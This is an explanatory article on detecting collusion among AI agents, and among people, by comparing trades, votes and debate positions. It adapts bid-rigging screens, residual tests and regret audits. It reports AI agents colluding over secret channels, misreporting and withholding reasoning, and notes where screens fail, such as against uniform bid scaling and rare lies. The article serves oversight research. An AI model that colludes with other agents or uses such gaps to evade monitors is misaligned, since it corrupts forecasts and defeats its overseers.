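# Detecting collusion by comparing behavior across markets, votes and debates

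## What is collusion across several mechanisms, and what record does it leave?

Collusion is secret or tacit cooperation among participants who ought to act separately. They do it for their own gain, and it harms others. The best-known cases come from auctions, where construction firms agree beforehand which of them will win a contract. Antitrust economists have built statistical tests that look for such agreements in the bids. Collusion can also arise in aggregation mechanisms, which are procedures that combine many agents' judgments into one forecast or decision, such as prediction markets, votes and debates before a judge. The agents may be people or AI systems, which today are mostly large language models (LLMs) that act on their own.

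If the same agents trade, vote and argue about the same questions, an analyst can compare their trades, votes and arguments. A group that coordinates false answers then has to make them look sincere in all three. No published study appears to have tested AI agents for collusion across trades, votes and debate positions together, so most of the evidence has to come from auctions, human markets, theory and narrower AI experiments.

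### The three mechanisms

In a prediction market, agents trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. An ordinary market needs a buyer and a seller for every trade. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) sets out the market scoring rule, which removes this requirement. The market always has a current probability, which anyone may replace. Once the outcome is known, whoever replaced it earns a score for the new probability and pays the previous trader's score for the old one. In effect, each trader earns the amount by which the trade improved the forecast. The price after every trade is public.

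In the logarithmic version, as *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) gives it, a trade pays b × ln(new probability ÷ old probability), where both probabilities belong to the outcome that actually occurs and b sets the stakes. Say the price of "yes" stands at 0.60, b is 100, and an agent who believes the chance is 0.75 moves the price there. If the answer is yes, the agent gains 100 × ln(0.75/0.60), or about 22. If it is no, the agent loses about 47. At a belief of 0.75 this averages out to an expected gain of 5.0. Stopping at 0.70 would bring 4.4, and overshooting to 0.90 would bring an expected loss of 4.2. Pushing the price down to 0.40, to make the event look unlikely, would cost the agent about 20 in expectation. So a lie in this market has a price. (The operator's own loss cannot exceed b × ln 2, about 69, if a yes-or-no market opens at even odds.)

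The incentive to move the price exactly to one's belief requires a trader who is risk neutral and cares only about the payoff of the current trade (Galanis 2026, *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*). An agent with a financial stake in something else, such as a decision that depends on the forecast, may have good reason to trade at a loss.

In a vote, each agent submits yes or no. *Condorcet Markets* (2023) formalizes the contrast with trading by representing a belief as a number between 0 and 1 and a vote as either 0 or 1. An agent who is 51% sure and one who is 99% sure therefore cast the same ballot. Majority rule is the usual first choice for combining the answers of several LLMs, according to *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025). Voters normally earn nothing for being right, so they give up no reward by voting against their beliefs. Some designs add a payment. *Eliciting Informed Preferences*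 (2025) proposes one in which voters first predict the result and earn a score for the prediction, while all votes still count equally. The tally is public in nearly any vote, but an analyst looking for collusion needs the individual ballots, which may stay secret.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced debate as AI safety researchers use the term. Two agents see a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the full transcript, which is kept on record, and picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's win is the other's loss, and the hope is that lying will be harder than refuting a lie.

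What counts as a false report depends on the kind of debate and on whether the debaters choose their sides. Some researchers use "debate" for a group discussion that ends in a majority vote, which Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, distinguish from debate before a judge. They also let both debaters choose their own positions, whereas some earlier experiments assigned the sides. If an agent argues against its belief because the organizer told it to, it is following instructions, so its argument doesn't count as a false report.

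A designer would run a market, a vote and a debate on the same question mostly because the best mechanism depends on how many agents are honest, which the designer does not know. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) put ten copies of a small language model through a market and a group debate. With nine honest agents and one instructed to mislead, debate reached 74.0% accuracy and the market 67.6%, though the error margins overlap. With one honest agent and nine misleading ones, debate fell to 44.0% and the market to 59.6%, a gap well outside the margins.

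The case for adding discussion to a vote is weaker. In the theoretical model of *Debate or Vote* (2025), discussion doesn't change an agent's expected belief in the right answer from round to round, and most of the improvement comes from the vote. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, found a small benefit on 202 forecasting questions. Log loss, a measure of forecasting error, fell by about 4% when three different models read each other's forecasts and reasons, but it didn't fall when the three were copies of one model. Discussion does at least leave a record of the agents' reasons, which prices and ballots don't contain.

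### What counts as collusion

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes the usual definition of collusion, in which several actors deviate from the rules in a coordinated way to gain an advantage at the expense of others. The actors may coordinate explicitly, through messages or agreements, or tacitly, by only watching and matching each other's moves.

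For aggregation mechanisms, collusion can be defined more narrowly as coordinated misreporting by a coalition. A misreport is a trade, vote or argument that does not reflect what the agent believes. A coalition is a group of agents who coordinate their reports against the purpose of the mechanism.

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, offer a formal version for teams of AI agents with a common task. Let F measure how well the team does what its designer intended. A coalition S of at least two agents is Δ-collusive if

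F(x\*) − F(x̃_S, x̄_rest) ≥ Δ,

where x\* is what the team would have done in normal operation, x̃_S is what the coalition did, and x̄_rest is a baseline for everyone else. With forecasting accuracy as F, the left side is the accuracy that the coalition destroyed. This is a useful measure of damage, but the inequality alone cannot separate a coalition from two agents who were honestly wrong about the same thing. That is why coordination and misreporting both have to be in the definition.

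A manipulator can misreport without partners. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) notes that a single trader can distort the final forecast of a scoring-rule market by waiting until the last stage to trade. Agents also hold information back without forming a coalition, which may be bad for the forecast. In Galanis's experiments, three AI agents with different private information traded in turn, and in some of the markets they could post public comments. In 99% of markets, the comments were on average much shorter than the agents' private reasoning and different in content.

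Honest agreement can be hard to distinguish from collusion. Begin and colleagues measured how often pairs of agents were wrong on the same questions. The errors of honest agents had a correlation of 0.70, where 1 would mean identical errors, compared with 0.34 for agents instructed to mislead. An analyst who flagged the most similar pairs would have picked the honest ones.

The rules also allow some cooperation, such as sharing evidence or changing one's mind after reading an opponent's argument, and this can be hard to distinguish from collusion. Nakamura and colleagues reproduce a message from a secret channel in which one agent claims a task that suits it and proposes that the two avoid duplicate work. That message would look like teamwork without a second one for comparison, in which an agent prompted to collude suggests that they leave the heavy work to the others.

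### Ten agents and 200 questions

In an invented example, ten AI agents, A1 to A10, face 200 yes-or-no questions about future events. On each question, they all receive the same background file and trade once each, in random order, under the logarithmic rule with b = 100. When the market closes, everyone sees the closing price and casts an unpaid, sealed vote. Finally, each agent chooses yes or no and submits an argument for it before reading anyone else's. A judge reads all ten arguments and picks the winning side, and the losing side pays it a fixed prize. The operator logs everything under the agents' names. In the version with collusion, A1, A2 and A3 have secretly agreed to push "yes" on a short list of questions.

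| Question | Agent | Price before → after trade | Vote | Debate side | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 | 0.60 → 0.75 | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 | A2 | 0.75 → 0.72 | yes | yes | yes |
| … | … | … | … | … | … |
| 2 | A1 | 0.50 → 0.35 | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | A2 | 0.35 → 0.30 | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | A4 | 0.30 → 0.33 | no | no | no |
| … | … | … | … | … | … |
| 200 | A10 | 0.81 → 0.84 | yes | yes | yes |

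The full table has 2,000 rows and 6,000 actions, plus the text of the arguments.

The market in the example pays out according to what really happened. In other markets a vote decides the payout, which changes the incentives. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) models two agents who first trade and then vote. The average vote decides what the contracts pay, so a trader can profit by voting for its own bet. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) describes a similar arrangement on Polymarket, a large prediction market, where users can challenge a proposed outcome by putting up money, and a vote weighted by the voters' stakes then settles the dispute. On such a platform, someone may vote falsely simply because of their trading position, an explanation that is ruled out when the vote doesn't affect the payout.

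An analyst can compare one agent's behavior across mechanisms. On question 2, A1 sold "yes" until its price fell to 0.35, then voted and argued for yes. This looks odd, but measuring how odd requires first converting all three actions into probabilities.

One can also compare two agents within one mechanism, for instance the votes of A1 and A2 over all 200 questions. Ten agents make 45 pairs, so there are 135 such comparisons across the three mechanisms. The evidence is then in the relation between agents. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) applies the same approach to models' internal states, comparing or combining readings from several agents to look for collusion.

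Finally, the analyst can compare one agent's trades with a different agent's votes, which gives 90 possible pairings. This matters if a coalition divides the work. A1 could take the trading losses from distorting the price but vote honestly, while A2 trades honestly and casts the false votes. Comparing votes with votes would then reveal nothing, because no two members misreport in the same mechanism.

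### Screens and proof

With this many comparisons, some pairs will look suspicious by chance. A statistical test therefore starts from a null hypothesis, which describes what the data would look like without collusion, and flags a pair if its data would be improbable under that hypothesis. A screen is a test that flags behavior for closer investigation without proving collusion. Its size is the chance that it flags honest agents, and its power is the chance that it flags colluding ones.

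Suppose each honest agent votes against the closing price on 10% of questions, independently of the others. Two honest agents would then both vote against the price on about 2 of the 200 questions. A simple screen that flags every pair that does so at least five times has a size of about 5%. Now suppose A1, A2 and A3 agree to vote yes on four questions where the price points to no, and vote honestly otherwise. The screen flags each pair of them with a probability of about 86%. Raising the cutoff to six cuts the size to 1.6%, but it also cuts the power to 58%. Improving both requires more data or a better test.

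Power also depends on how noisy the data are. Schneider and Schramm's study had about as many questions as the example and used the usual 5% significance level. Discussion among different models reduced log loss by 0.020 when they all had the same information, and by 0.022 when each had its own. Only the smaller reduction was statistically significant, because the larger reduction varied about twice as much from question to question.

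A flag from such a screen is weak evidence by itself. In the example, three of the 45 pairs are colluding. At a cutoff of five, the screen would flag on average two or three of them and about three of the 42 innocent pairs, so a flagged pair is slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty. This assumes that honest agents depart from the price independently. If they share a base model and tend to make the same mistakes, the false positive rate could be far above 5%.

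According to Idowu and colleagues, regulators of human markets deal with this by monitoring continuously and starting a deeper audit once red flags pass some threshold. For AI agents, an audit could mean reconstructing their full interaction history, or replaying an episode with communication cut off to see whether the pattern persists. Messages are useful evidence but not conclusive either. Nakamura and colleagues found agents that planned to collude in their messages and then often chose actions that were not collusive.

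## How is bid rigging detected in a single market?

Most collusion screens come from procurement auctions, in which firms submit sealed bids for a government job and the lowest bid wins. When firms collude, those that have agreed to lose either don't bid or submit cover bids, which are too high to win but make the auction look competitive. A cover bid is a misreport, because it doesn't reflect what the job would cost that firm. The tests below look for differences between cover bids and honest ones, and all of them need data that a market, a vote or a debate may not produce.

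### Losing bids that ignore costs

An honest firm's bid depends on its costs even when it loses. A firm with idle machines and a depot near the site will usually bid less than a distant, busy competitor. Porter and Zona (1993), in *Detection of Bid Rigging in Procurement Auctions*, used this fact to examine auctions for state highway contracts. Several members of the ring of colluding firms bid on most jobs, one of them seriously and the others with phony higher bids, and they did not take turns winning.

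*Deciding Between Competition and Collusion* (Bajari and Ye, 2003) describes a two-step test. The analyst first estimates how well cost measures predict which firm submits the lowest bid, then uses the same measures to predict the whole ranking of bids. If everyone bids honestly, costs should carry the same weight in both estimates. In a ring, the designated winner may well have the lowest costs, but nobody has a reason to make the cover bids follow the order of the losing firms' costs. If three losing firms are 40, 80 and 150 miles from the site, cover bids written without regard to costs would rise with distance only one time in six, while honest bids would do so more often.

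Porter and Zona found that both the bids and their ranks followed costs among firms outside the ring, while the ranks of the ring's higher bids had no relation to costs. The comparison worked because only some of the firms belonged to the ring, and the others bid honestly.

Forecasting has no construction costs, so an analyst would need some other public fact that predicts how the agents should rank, such as which documents each received or how accurate each has been on similar questions. The ten agents in the invented example all read the same background file, so their documents can't be used to predict a ranking. An operator could fix that by giving the agents different documents at random. The analyst also needs actions that can be ranked, such as probabilities or a judge's scores for individual arguments, because yes-or-no ballots only split the agents into two groups.

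### Residuals and response rules

Bajari and Ye developed two tests for bid rigging that don't require a list of suspects. Their data cover auctions for seal coating, a cheap treatment that extends the life of a road, in Minnesota and the Dakotas between 1994 and 1998. The owner of the largest firm (firm 2 in the data) had gone to prison for bid rigging in the 1980s, and the owner of firm 5 had paid a fine for rigging bids with firm 2. The tests use 450 bids from the 138 auctions that had a government engineer's cost estimate.

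The first step is a regression that predicts each bid from public information:

bid ÷ engineer's estimate = constant + β₁ ln(own distance + 1) + β₂ (own capacity in use) + β₃ (largest free capacity among rivals) + β₄ ln(nearest rival's distance + 1) + β₅ (share of past work in this state) + ε.

Each project and each of the 11 largest firms also gets its own constant. The results make economic sense, since a fully booked firm bid higher than an idle one by about 17% of the engineer's estimate, and doubling a firm's distance added about 3%. The last term, ε, is the residual, the part of a bid that public information does not explain. Among honest firms it reflects private knowledge, such as a good price from a supplier.

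Conditional independence means that, given the public information, knowing one firm's residual doesn't help predict another's. Bids from firms that don't collude should satisfy this condition if the firms' private costs are unrelated. Cover bids may violate it, because a ring member has to bid high exactly when its partner bids low.

Suppose two firms, X and Y, bid in a market where bids normally equal 0.90 of the engineer's estimate, plus another 0.10 of the estimate for every hundred miles of distance.

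| Project | X: miles | X: expected bid | X: actual bid | X: residual | Y: miles | Y: expected bid | Y: actual bid | Y: residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.95 | 1.01 | +0.06 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.96 | −0.04 |
| 2 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.95 | −0.05 | 50 | 0.95 | 1.01 | +0.06 |
| 3 | 150 | 1.05 | 1.08 | +0.03 | 150 | 1.05 | 1.07 | +0.02 |
| 4 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.91 | −0.04 | 200 | 1.10 | 1.13 | +0.03 |
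| 5 | 200 | 1.10 | 1.14 | +0.04 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| 6 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.96 | −0.04 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.98 | −0.02 |

The two columns of residuals have a correlation r of −0.68. Whether that is surprising depends on the number of projects n. The Fisher transformation converts r into Z = ½ ln[(1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)], and Z × √(n − 3) is roughly standard normal if the true correlation is zero. With six projects, Z is −0.84, and multiplying by √3 gives −1.4. Significance at the 5% level requires a value beyond ±1.96, so six projects are too few for this correlation to be significant. The same correlation over 67 projects would give −6.7.

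Bajari and Ye ran this test on the 23 pairs of firms that had bid against each other at least four times. Four pairs failed, compared with about one expected by chance. Three of the four had met in 15 auctions or fewer, and people in the industry said the firms in each of those pairs worked in different submarkets. The remaining pair, firms 2 and 4, had a correlation of −0.52 over 67 auctions and a test statistic of −4.7.

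The correlation between firms 2 and 4 could, however, be mostly an artifact of the regression. Including a separate constant for each project forces the residuals within a project to add up to zero, so if one bidder's residual is high, the others' must be low on average. With three independent, equally noisy bidders, this alone produces a correlation of −0.5, and these auctions had 3.3 bidders on average. With ten agents the effect is only about −0.11, but an analyst who removes each question's average should still compare correlations with that value instead of zero.

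The other test concerns exchangeability, the condition that agents in the same circumstances behave according to the same rule, whoever their rivals are. If firm 2 bids higher when its nearest rival is farther away, then firm 5 should do so to the same degree. Bajari and Ye fit the regression twice, once with separate coefficients for the two firms and once with four shared ones (for own distance, own capacity, rivals' capacity and rivals' distance). The shared version always fits a little worse. An F-test measures whether the loss of fit is too large to be chance:

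F = [(SSR_shared − SSR_separate) ÷ number of constraints] ÷ [SSR_separate ÷ degrees of freedom],

where SSR is the sum of squared residuals.

Among the 23 pairs, only firms 2 and 5 failed the test (F = 3.9, p = 0.004). The violation was modest, since making the two firms share coefficients increased the unexplained variation by only about 6%. With 23 pairs tested, the probability that at least one would reach a p-value this low by chance is up to 9%. The test also barely rejected a common rule for all 11 large firms together (p = 0.047).

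Bajari and Ye treated these two pairs as candidates and then estimated the profits that each explanation implied. Two experienced contractors said that the median markup in the industry was about 5% and that only one in a hundred exceeded 15%. If firms 2 and 5 had colluded, a tenth of all markups would have exceeded 58%. Competition fit the contractors' beliefs much better, and the calculation gave it a probability close to 1. But both contractors ran firms among the 11 largest in the market being studied. Even under competition, the model put a tenth of markups above 24%, which doesn't agree well with the contractors' estimates.

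Missing variables are probably the main practical danger. In an early version of the regression, which had no term for past work in the state, many pairs failed both tests. Contractors who saw the pattern pointed out that familiarity with state regulations affects costs, and most of the failures went away once the term was added. The factors that affect an AI agent's behavior are harder to list. If two agents use the same search tool and the analyst doesn't know about it, their residuals will be correlated without any collusion.

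Linked trades, votes and debates have the advantage of providing many observations of the same pair. A pair that acts on all 200 questions in the example would fail the independence test at a correlation of about 0.14, compared with 0.24 for a pair that meets 67 times and 0.63 for one that meets ten times. The public information has to include whatever each agent saw before acting. In a market, that includes the current price, because a trader who moves a price from 0.75 to 0.72 is reacting to the previous trader. Sealed votes and simultaneous arguments are simpler because agents don't see each other's actions first. The residual of a vote is the vote (0 or 1) minus the probability of a yes given the public information. Exchangeability can also be tested in the market. If it holds, A2 should correct an overpriced contract to the same degree whether A1 or A4 moved the price there. Random trading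 order, as in the example, makes that comparison fair.

Neither test helps, though, if public circumstances never change. Bajari and Ye prove that the bids in a competitive market can then look identical to those in a market with a partial cartel. Even when circumstances do change, a sophisticated cartel can satisfy both conditions, for instance by having every firm multiply its honest bid by 1.1.

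### Bids that are too similar

Variance screens need much less data, only the bids. The Swiss competition authority found in its cases that bid rigging reduces the variance of bids, according to the Swiss note in the OECD's *Data Screening Tools for Competition Investigations* (2022). The usual measure is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Bids of 100, 104, 111 and 125 have a coefficient of about 10%. If a ring submits 110, 115, 116 and 117 instead, the coefficient falls to 2.7%.

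The second set of bids also has a gap between the winning bid and the losing bids, because the ring has to make sure its chosen firm wins. Swiss Economics' *Detecting Bid Rigging* describes a marker for this gap, the normalized distance between the two lowest bids. One way to normalize the distance is to divide it by the standard deviation of the losing bids, which gives 0.4 for the competitive bids and 5 for the rigged ones.

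Switzerland provides the best-known case of a screen that led to an investigation. In 2008 its competition commission began a project to develop a simple statistical screen that would work without help from cartel members, according to Karagök's (2024) presentation for the commission. Imhof, Karagök and Rutz (2018), in *Screening for Bid Rigging*, applied such screens to road construction contracts without any prior information about collusion. They were looking for partial collusion, which involves only some firms or some contracts. Many standard markers miss it because the honest bids dilute the pattern, so they combined several screens to identify suspicious contracts and then the firms behind them. This isolated a group of firms that appeared to submit cover bids and, to some extent, to take turns winning. The commission used these results to open what became the See-Gaster investigation.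 Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues (2019), in *Using Close Bids to Detect Cartels in Procurement Auctions*, cite the Swiss study as an example of how screens alone can start an investigation that ends in a successful prosecution.

Low variance would be a risky warning sign among forecasters. Construction firms have different costs, so their bids ought to differ, while ten honest agents with the same background file ought to give similar probabilities. The analyst would need a benchmark for normal disagreement on each kind of question, ideally from agents known to be honest. Sequential trades don't supply separate estimates, because every trader starts from the last price, but sealed forecasts collected before trading opens would. For votes, variance adds no information because it can be calculated from the tally. In a debate, the closest equivalent of the gap between the two lowest bids is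 the judge's scores, which could show whether there was a suspiciously clear winner.

### Missing close losers

In *Robust Screens for Non-Competitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2021) studied about 7,100 municipal and 78,000 national auctions in Japan. For each bid, they calculated the gap to the best rival bid as a share of the highest price the government would accept. Negative gaps are wins and positive gaps are losses. Both datasets had conspicuously few gaps near zero, which means firms seldom won or lost by a very small margin.

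This is suspicious because a winner with no close rival could have charged more. Suppose a firm with cost c chooses a bid b, and believes that it will win with probability D(b). If it is competing, no higher bid b′ can offer it more expected profit:

(b − c) × D(b) ≥ (b′ − c) × D(b′).

Rearranging gives

b × D(b) − b′ × D(b′) ≥ c × [D(b) − D(b′)].

The right side cannot be negative, because costs are not negative and a higher bid never wins more often. So b × D(b) must be at least b′ × D(b′). Raising a bid by 1% must therefore reduce the chance of winning by at least about 1%, for example from 25% to 24.75%. If almost nobody bids just above the winner, a small increase hardly reduces the chance of winning, and the inequality fails.

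This argument holds whatever the firm knew about its own costs or its rivals. The analyst can't see the firm's beliefs D(b), but can estimate their average from how often slightly higher bids would have won. This works if firms observe past results and make no systematic errors, because their mistakes then average out. The analyst may select auctions by anything the firm knew when it bid, such as the location or the bid itself. Selecting only auctions that the firm won would bias the estimate, because the firm didn't know it would win.

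Chassang and colleagues illustrate the method with the city of Tsuchiura, where earlier research had found evidence of collusion. If firms had raised their bids by 0.08%, they would have lost almost none of the auctions they won. From this alone, the researchers concluded with 95% confidence that at most 87% of the bids were competitive. Cutting bids by 2% would have raised the average chance of winning from 22.6% to 66.2%. A firm with a 10% markup could have more than doubled its expected profit this way, so its failure to bid lower also needs explaining. Using both deviations, a tiny margin for tied bids and an assumed minimum markup of 2.5%, the researchers lowered the maximum share of competitive bids to 40%.

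The screen is much weaker when the data mix collusive and competitive auctions. Across all the auctions in either dataset, considering small bid increases alone exposed very few noncompetitive bids, because bids from competitive auctions filled in the gap. Part of the evidence that the pattern reflects collusion comes from four rings of national bidders that Japan's Fair Trade Commission investigated. In three of them, the gap disappeared after the investigation began. Members of the fourth initially denied the charges and seem to have continued colluding for some time. The model assumes that winning one contract doesn't affect the cost of the next, so a firm that is saving capacity for later could fail the test without colluding.

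The earlier study by Kawai and colleagues compares firms that narrowly won auctions with firms that narrowly lost. Under competition, the two groups should be similar on average. If the narrow winner is usually the firm that held the previous contract, a ring may be assigning jobs to incumbents. Among roughly 18,000 municipal auctions, narrow winners and losers differed in incumbency and backlog of work, but only where winning bids were high. The test rejected competition for six of the 30 most active groups of bidders, when one or two rejections would be expected by chance.

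Debates could support this second comparison if the judge gave numerical scores. An analyst could then check whether narrow winners and narrow losers differ in some way that should be irrelevant, such as whose turn it was to win. The missing-bids test requires more information, because the analyst must know what each agent would have earned from a different action. Unpaid votes produce no earnings to compare. The logarithmic market meets this requirement better than an auction does, because its payment rule applies to any price the agent might have chosen.

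### Screens that learn from past cartels

Machine-learning screens combine many such statistics and are trained on tenders (individual auctions) already labeled as collusive or competitive. Their reported accuracy is high but depends heavily on the test data.

Imhof, Viklund and Huber (2025), in *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks*, used data from 13 markets in seven countries. Their model calculates statistics such as the coefficient of variation for each tender, then adds information from similar tenders. Two tenders count as similar if they share many bidders and took place close together in time, so a normal-looking tender among a cartel's other tenders still looks suspicious. To see how well the model transfers, they trained it on all but one market and tested it on the one left out. Average accuracy was 91% on eight markets from Switzerland and Okinawa,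 and 84% after they added markets from Brazil, Finland and Sweden.

About 60% of the tenders in the original eight markets were labeled collusive, so flagging every tender would have been about 60% accurate. Collusion is much rarer in most places. If a screen misclassified 9% of collusive tenders and 9% of competitive ones, and only 5% of tenders were collusive, about two thirds of the tenders it flagged would be competitive. The labels are also uncertain. Authorities established collusion in only one of the four Okinawa markets, and rigging may have continued in two of the others during the period labeled competitive.

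The Californian data give a better idea of the false-alarm rate. No court had found collusion in them, and the model classified 94% to 99% of the 1,245 tenders as competitive. If all of them were competitive, the model raised between about 12 and 75 false alarms. It performed poorly on the US milk market, where rigging had barely changed the distribution of bids. Earlier models were also less accurate when some bidders were outside the cartel, at 61% to 77%, compared with 84% when every bidder belonged to it.

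Electricity markets are closer to the problem of linked mechanisms. In *Machine Learning for Detecting Collusion and Capacity Withholding in Wholesale Electricity Markets*, Proz and Huber (2025) studied two Italian cases in which producers held back supply in the day-ahead market to charge more in the balancing market, which balances the grid at short notice. When the data contained only the suspected producers, adding day-ahead statistics raised accuracy to about 95%. It didn't help on larger samples that included other producers, where the balancing market's own statistics were enough for 98%. Both samples were half collusive by design, and the 95% figure is based on only 173 tenders. The results also come from just two cases, so they are weak evidence of how the model would do on a third.

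It is hard to train a model to detect collusion among AI forecasters for lack of labeled examples. An operator could produce some by instructing agents to collude, but the model might then recognize only that kind of collusion.

A recent alternative needs neither training examples nor losing bids. *Recurrent losers* (Villamil and Kertész, 2026) looks for firms that lose to one particular competitor unusually often. If two firms meet in ten tenders with four bidders each, and all bidders have equal chances, each firm would win 2.5 tenders on average, and a given one of them would win seven or more only 0.35% of the time. Applied to 200,065 public works contracts in the Philippines, the test flagged 8,728 such relationships, after a correction meant to keep false discoveries to about 5%. That 5% holds only if all bidders in a tender are equally likely to win. A firm with lower prices than a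 competitor will also beat it repeatedly, so the true share of innocent pairs is unknown. There is some outside support for the test, since two of three offices named in bid-rigging referrals ranked among the twelve with the highest share of affected tenders.

Debates between two agents produce this kind of record. An analyst would have to replace the assumption of equal chances with each agent's usual win rate against opponents of similar skill, and the same pairs would have to meet repeatedly. The ten-agent debate in the example doesn't qualify, because the judge picks a winning side rather than a single winner.

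### Auditing an algorithm by its regret

Pricing algorithms may arrive at high prices without exchanging any messages, which leaves an investigator no agreement to find. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) and Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) proposed auditing these algorithms by measuring their calibrated regret. Regret is the extra profit a different choice would have earned. Calibrated regret is a stricter version that the auditor calculates separately for each price the algorithm used.

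Suppose a seller with a unit cost of 2 charges 10 in 60 of 100 rounds and sells four units each time, for a profit of 32. At a price of 8, it would have sold seven units in each of those rounds and earned 42. In the other 40 rounds it charged 8, and no other price would have earned more. Its calibrated regret, the average profit it missed per round, is 0.6 × 10 = 6. A competitive seller that learns from experience should bring its regret close to zero. A colluding seller keeps forgoing the profit from undercutting its partners, so its regret stays high. This reasoning is related to the missing-bids test. Chassang and colleagues note that a version of their results would hold for bidders who only learn to avoid regret, without assuming that their beliefs are correct from the start.

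In a real market, the hard part is estimating what would have sold at prices nobody charged. A logarithmic prediction market avoids this because, once the outcome is known, the payment rule gives the profit from every price the agent could have set. Suppose an agent moved the price to 0.75 on 40 questions and half turned out yes. Moving it to 0.50 each time would have earned an average of 14.4 points more per trade at b = 100, which is the agent's regret for that price. The audit then amounts to checking calibration, or whether events the agent gives a 75% chance happen about 75% of the time.

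Calibrated regret is poor at detecting a coalition that rarely lies. Suppose that 36 of an agent's 40 trades were honest and came out yes three quarters of the time, while on the other four the agent believed the chance was only 25%. The expected share of yes outcomes is then 70%, and the lies add about 0.6 points of regret per trade. An honest agent would average about 1.25 points over 40 trades through luck alone, and an honest but overconfident agent could fail the audit badly. Because the test uses only one agent's record at a time, it can't distinguish an agent that colludes from one that forecasts poorly.

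Regret would be meaningful for votes only if agents were paid for accuracy. In a debate, the prize is the payoff, but the auditor would also need to know whether the agent would have won by arguing the opposite side or using a different argument. With a human judge, the auditor would mostly be guessing. If the judge is an AI model, the operator could rerun the debate with the argument changed and count how often the verdict changes.

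## How can a trade, a vote and a debate position be compared?

Trades, votes and debate positions have no common unit, unlike auction bids, which are all amounts of money. To compare them, an analyst has to convert each one into an implied belief, the probability an agent would have to hold for its action to be sincere. The cross-mechanism gap is the difference between the beliefs implied by one agent's actions on the same question in two mechanisms. A large gap may point to a misreport, but honest agents also produce gaps, and every conversion depends on assumptions that can be wrong.

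### From actions to beliefs

Trades are the most informative of the three. Suppose an agent with belief q moves the price of "yes" from p₀ to p in the logarithmic market. Its expected profit is

b × [q ln(p ÷ p₀) + (1 − q) ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − p₀))].

The slope of this expression with respect to p is b × [q ÷ p − (1 − q) ÷ (1 − p)], which is zero only when p equals q. The agent therefore earns the most by moving the price exactly to its own probability, and the analyst can read the agent's belief off the new price. This requires that the agent is risk-neutral, has no outside stake, has enough money for the whole move and trades only once.

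A vote shows only a range in which the agent's probability lies. An agent that votes for the likelier outcome votes yes at any probability above 50%. The cutoff moves if one kind of mistake is worse than the other. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) uses the standard formula: if missing a real event is r times as bad as a false alarm, a risk-neutral agent should act once its probability exceeds 1 ÷ (r + 1). With r = 4 the cutoff is 20%, so an agent can sincerely vote to close a bridge that it thinks is probably safe.

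An analyst who doesn't know the cutoff can estimate it from past decisions. Smolin and Wilder do this with the model

ln[P(yes) ÷ P(no)] = α + β ln[z ÷ (1 − z)],

where z is the agent's belief and P(yes) is the chance that it chooses yes. The cutoff is the belief at which both choices are equally likely, which is where ln[z ÷ (1 − z)] equals −α ÷ β. A large β means that the agent rarely departs from its cutoff.

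The side that an agent chooses in a debate also gives a range for its probability, but only if we assume that the agent expects the judge to get the question right. A debater who wants to win picks the side that the judge will probably favor, which may not be the side the debater thinks is more likely to be correct. If the debater also states a probability, the analyst has an exact number, but the agent has no incentive to state it honestly unless the operator scores it against the outcome.

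Competition may also distort the probability an agent states. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) uses the fact that only one debater can win, so the two chances of winning must add up to 100%. If both models claim to be the likely winner, at least one is overconfident. A probability that an agent states privately before the debate is probably a better measure of its belief.

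### Measuring the gap

The log-odds of a probability p are ln[p ÷ (1 − p)]. They are zero when p is 0.50, positive when it is higher and negative when it is lower. Suppose an agent moves the price from 0.50 to 0.70, then argues for "no" and states a probability of 0.30. The table also includes a "no" vote for comparison.

| Action | Implied belief in "yes" | Log-odds | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
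| Moves the price from 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.85 | Risk neutral, enough money, no other stake |
| Votes no | At most 0.50 | At most 0 | Votes for the likelier outcome |
| Chooses to argue for no | At most 0.50 | At most 0 | Expects the judge to be right |
| States 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.85 | States its real belief |

The gap between the trade and the stated probability is 0.85 − (−0.85), or about 1.69 using unrounded values, which means the odds differ by a factor of 5.4. For the vote, the analyst can calculate only the minimum gap, which is the distance from 0.85 to the nearest end of the vote's range, also 0.85. In the ten-agent example, A1 sold question 2 down to 0.35 (−0.62) and then voted yes, so its gap is at least 0.62.

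Plain differences between probabilities hide large contradictions near 0 and 1, though they are easier to understand than log-odds. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) compares a forecaster that gives an event 50% and its opposite 60% with one that gives them 89% and 1%. Each pair's total is ten percentage points away from 100%, but in log-odds the first contradiction is 0.41 and the second is 2.50.

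Log-odds, by contrast, exaggerate small differences between probabilities near 0 or 1. The log-odds of 0.99 and 0.999 differ by 2.3, more than the gap in the worked case, although few agents could tell those two probabilities apart. A stated probability of exactly 0 or 1 would make the gap infinite. Smolin and Wilder limit stated probabilities to between 0.0001 and 0.9999, but an analyst looking for misreports would probably want much tighter limits, such as 0.02 and 0.98.

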